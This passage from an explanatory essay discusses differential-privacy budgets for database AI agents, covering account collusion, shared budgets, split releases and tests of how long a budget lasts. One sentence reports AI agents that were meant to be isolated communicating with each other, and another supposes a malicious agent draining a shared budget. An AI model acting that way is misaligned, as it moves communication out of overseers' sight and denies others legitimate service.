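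*PlanTwin* (2026) tested what happens when budgets run out. It gave an agent a simpler kind of budget, a limit on how much it could disclose about each object, and ran it through 58 tasks in a row. The agent used up the budgets, and the system excluded eight objects completely, but the agent's plan quality score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. That is encouraging, although losing those details may matter less to a planner that works from summaries than to an analyst who needs exact figures.

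### When agents pool their answers

Separate privacy budgets for each agent work only if the agents don't share their answers. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) proves that several accounts working together are equivalent to one account that asks all their questions. If ten agents each have a budget of ε = 1, someone who collects all their answers may learn as much as a single agent with a budget of ε = 10. In August 2026 the evaluator METR reported that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating.

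The employer can avoid this risk by setting one budget for the payroll that all agents share. But one busy or malicious agent can then use up the budget for everyone, so the employer may also want to limit each agent's share.

Several agents can get answers to the same question without using more of the shared privacy budget than the most accurate answer uses alone. *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (2026) calls a system collusion-resistant if any group of askers who combine their answers learns no more than the largest single budget among them allows. One way to achieve this is to compute the most accurate noisy answer first, then add more noise to it for everyone with a smaller budget. Combining the answers then reveals no more than the most accurate one does. If agents ask different questions, each question still uses up part of the shared budget.

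### Questions about one person

Differential privacy exists to prevent anyone from learning one person's salary, so the noise it adds unavoidably ruins answers about individuals, which is a common objection to it. If Alice asks what Bob earns, the noise at ε = 1 has a scale of 200,000, which makes the answer useless.

Alice is allowed to know Bob's salary, so there is no reason to hide it from her. Permissions can determine which records an asker sees exactly, and noise can protect the other records. Sadia and colleagues call this a split release. In their hospital example, a doctor gets exact statistics about her own patients and noisy ones about the rest. The exact answers don't weaken the protection of the other patients, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever the doctor already knows.

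The noise can also be smaller if the policy already lets the asker see some of the records behind a single combined figure. In tests where the asker could see 90% of the main records, Sadia and colleagues reduced the noise by 11% to 56%, depending on the data.

This answers the objection for large databases but not for a payroll of five people. Everyone on that payroll is allowed to know the exact average, and any four employees who pool their salaries can use it to work out the fifth. Adding enough noise to prevent that would make the average useless, and reducing the scale of the noise to 1,000 would take an ε of 40, which is too large to protect anyone. The employer should therefore choose a short list of exact statistics, check what they reveal together, and refuse all others. A fixed list also keeps refusals from leaking information, because it does not depend on who asks or what the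 answer would be.

### Finding out whether a budget lasts

How long a budget lasts depends on how many different questions people ask and how large the groups they ask about are. In a company of 5,000, an employer who accepts an average error of 1,000 can answer 25 different questions about average pay across the company with a total ε of 1. In a department of 50, the answer to a single question has an average error of 4,000, even if that question uses the whole budget.

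To test whether this is enough in practice, companies that already use database agents could record a year of statistical queries, including retries, and remove exact repeats. Researchers could then answer the remaining queries with a total ε of 1, then 3, then 10, and count how many answers are accurate enough for their purpose each time. They should run the test once with a separate privacy budget for each agent and once with a shared one. They should also try differencing and reconstruction attacks on the exact answers, to see how much the agents' ordinary work reveals.

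Database agents should add noise to statistics by default if most of a year's answers stay accurate on a shared budget of about 1. If the budget runs out within weeks, employers would do better to publish a fixed set of statistics and let agents answer other questions only for people allowed to read the underlying records.
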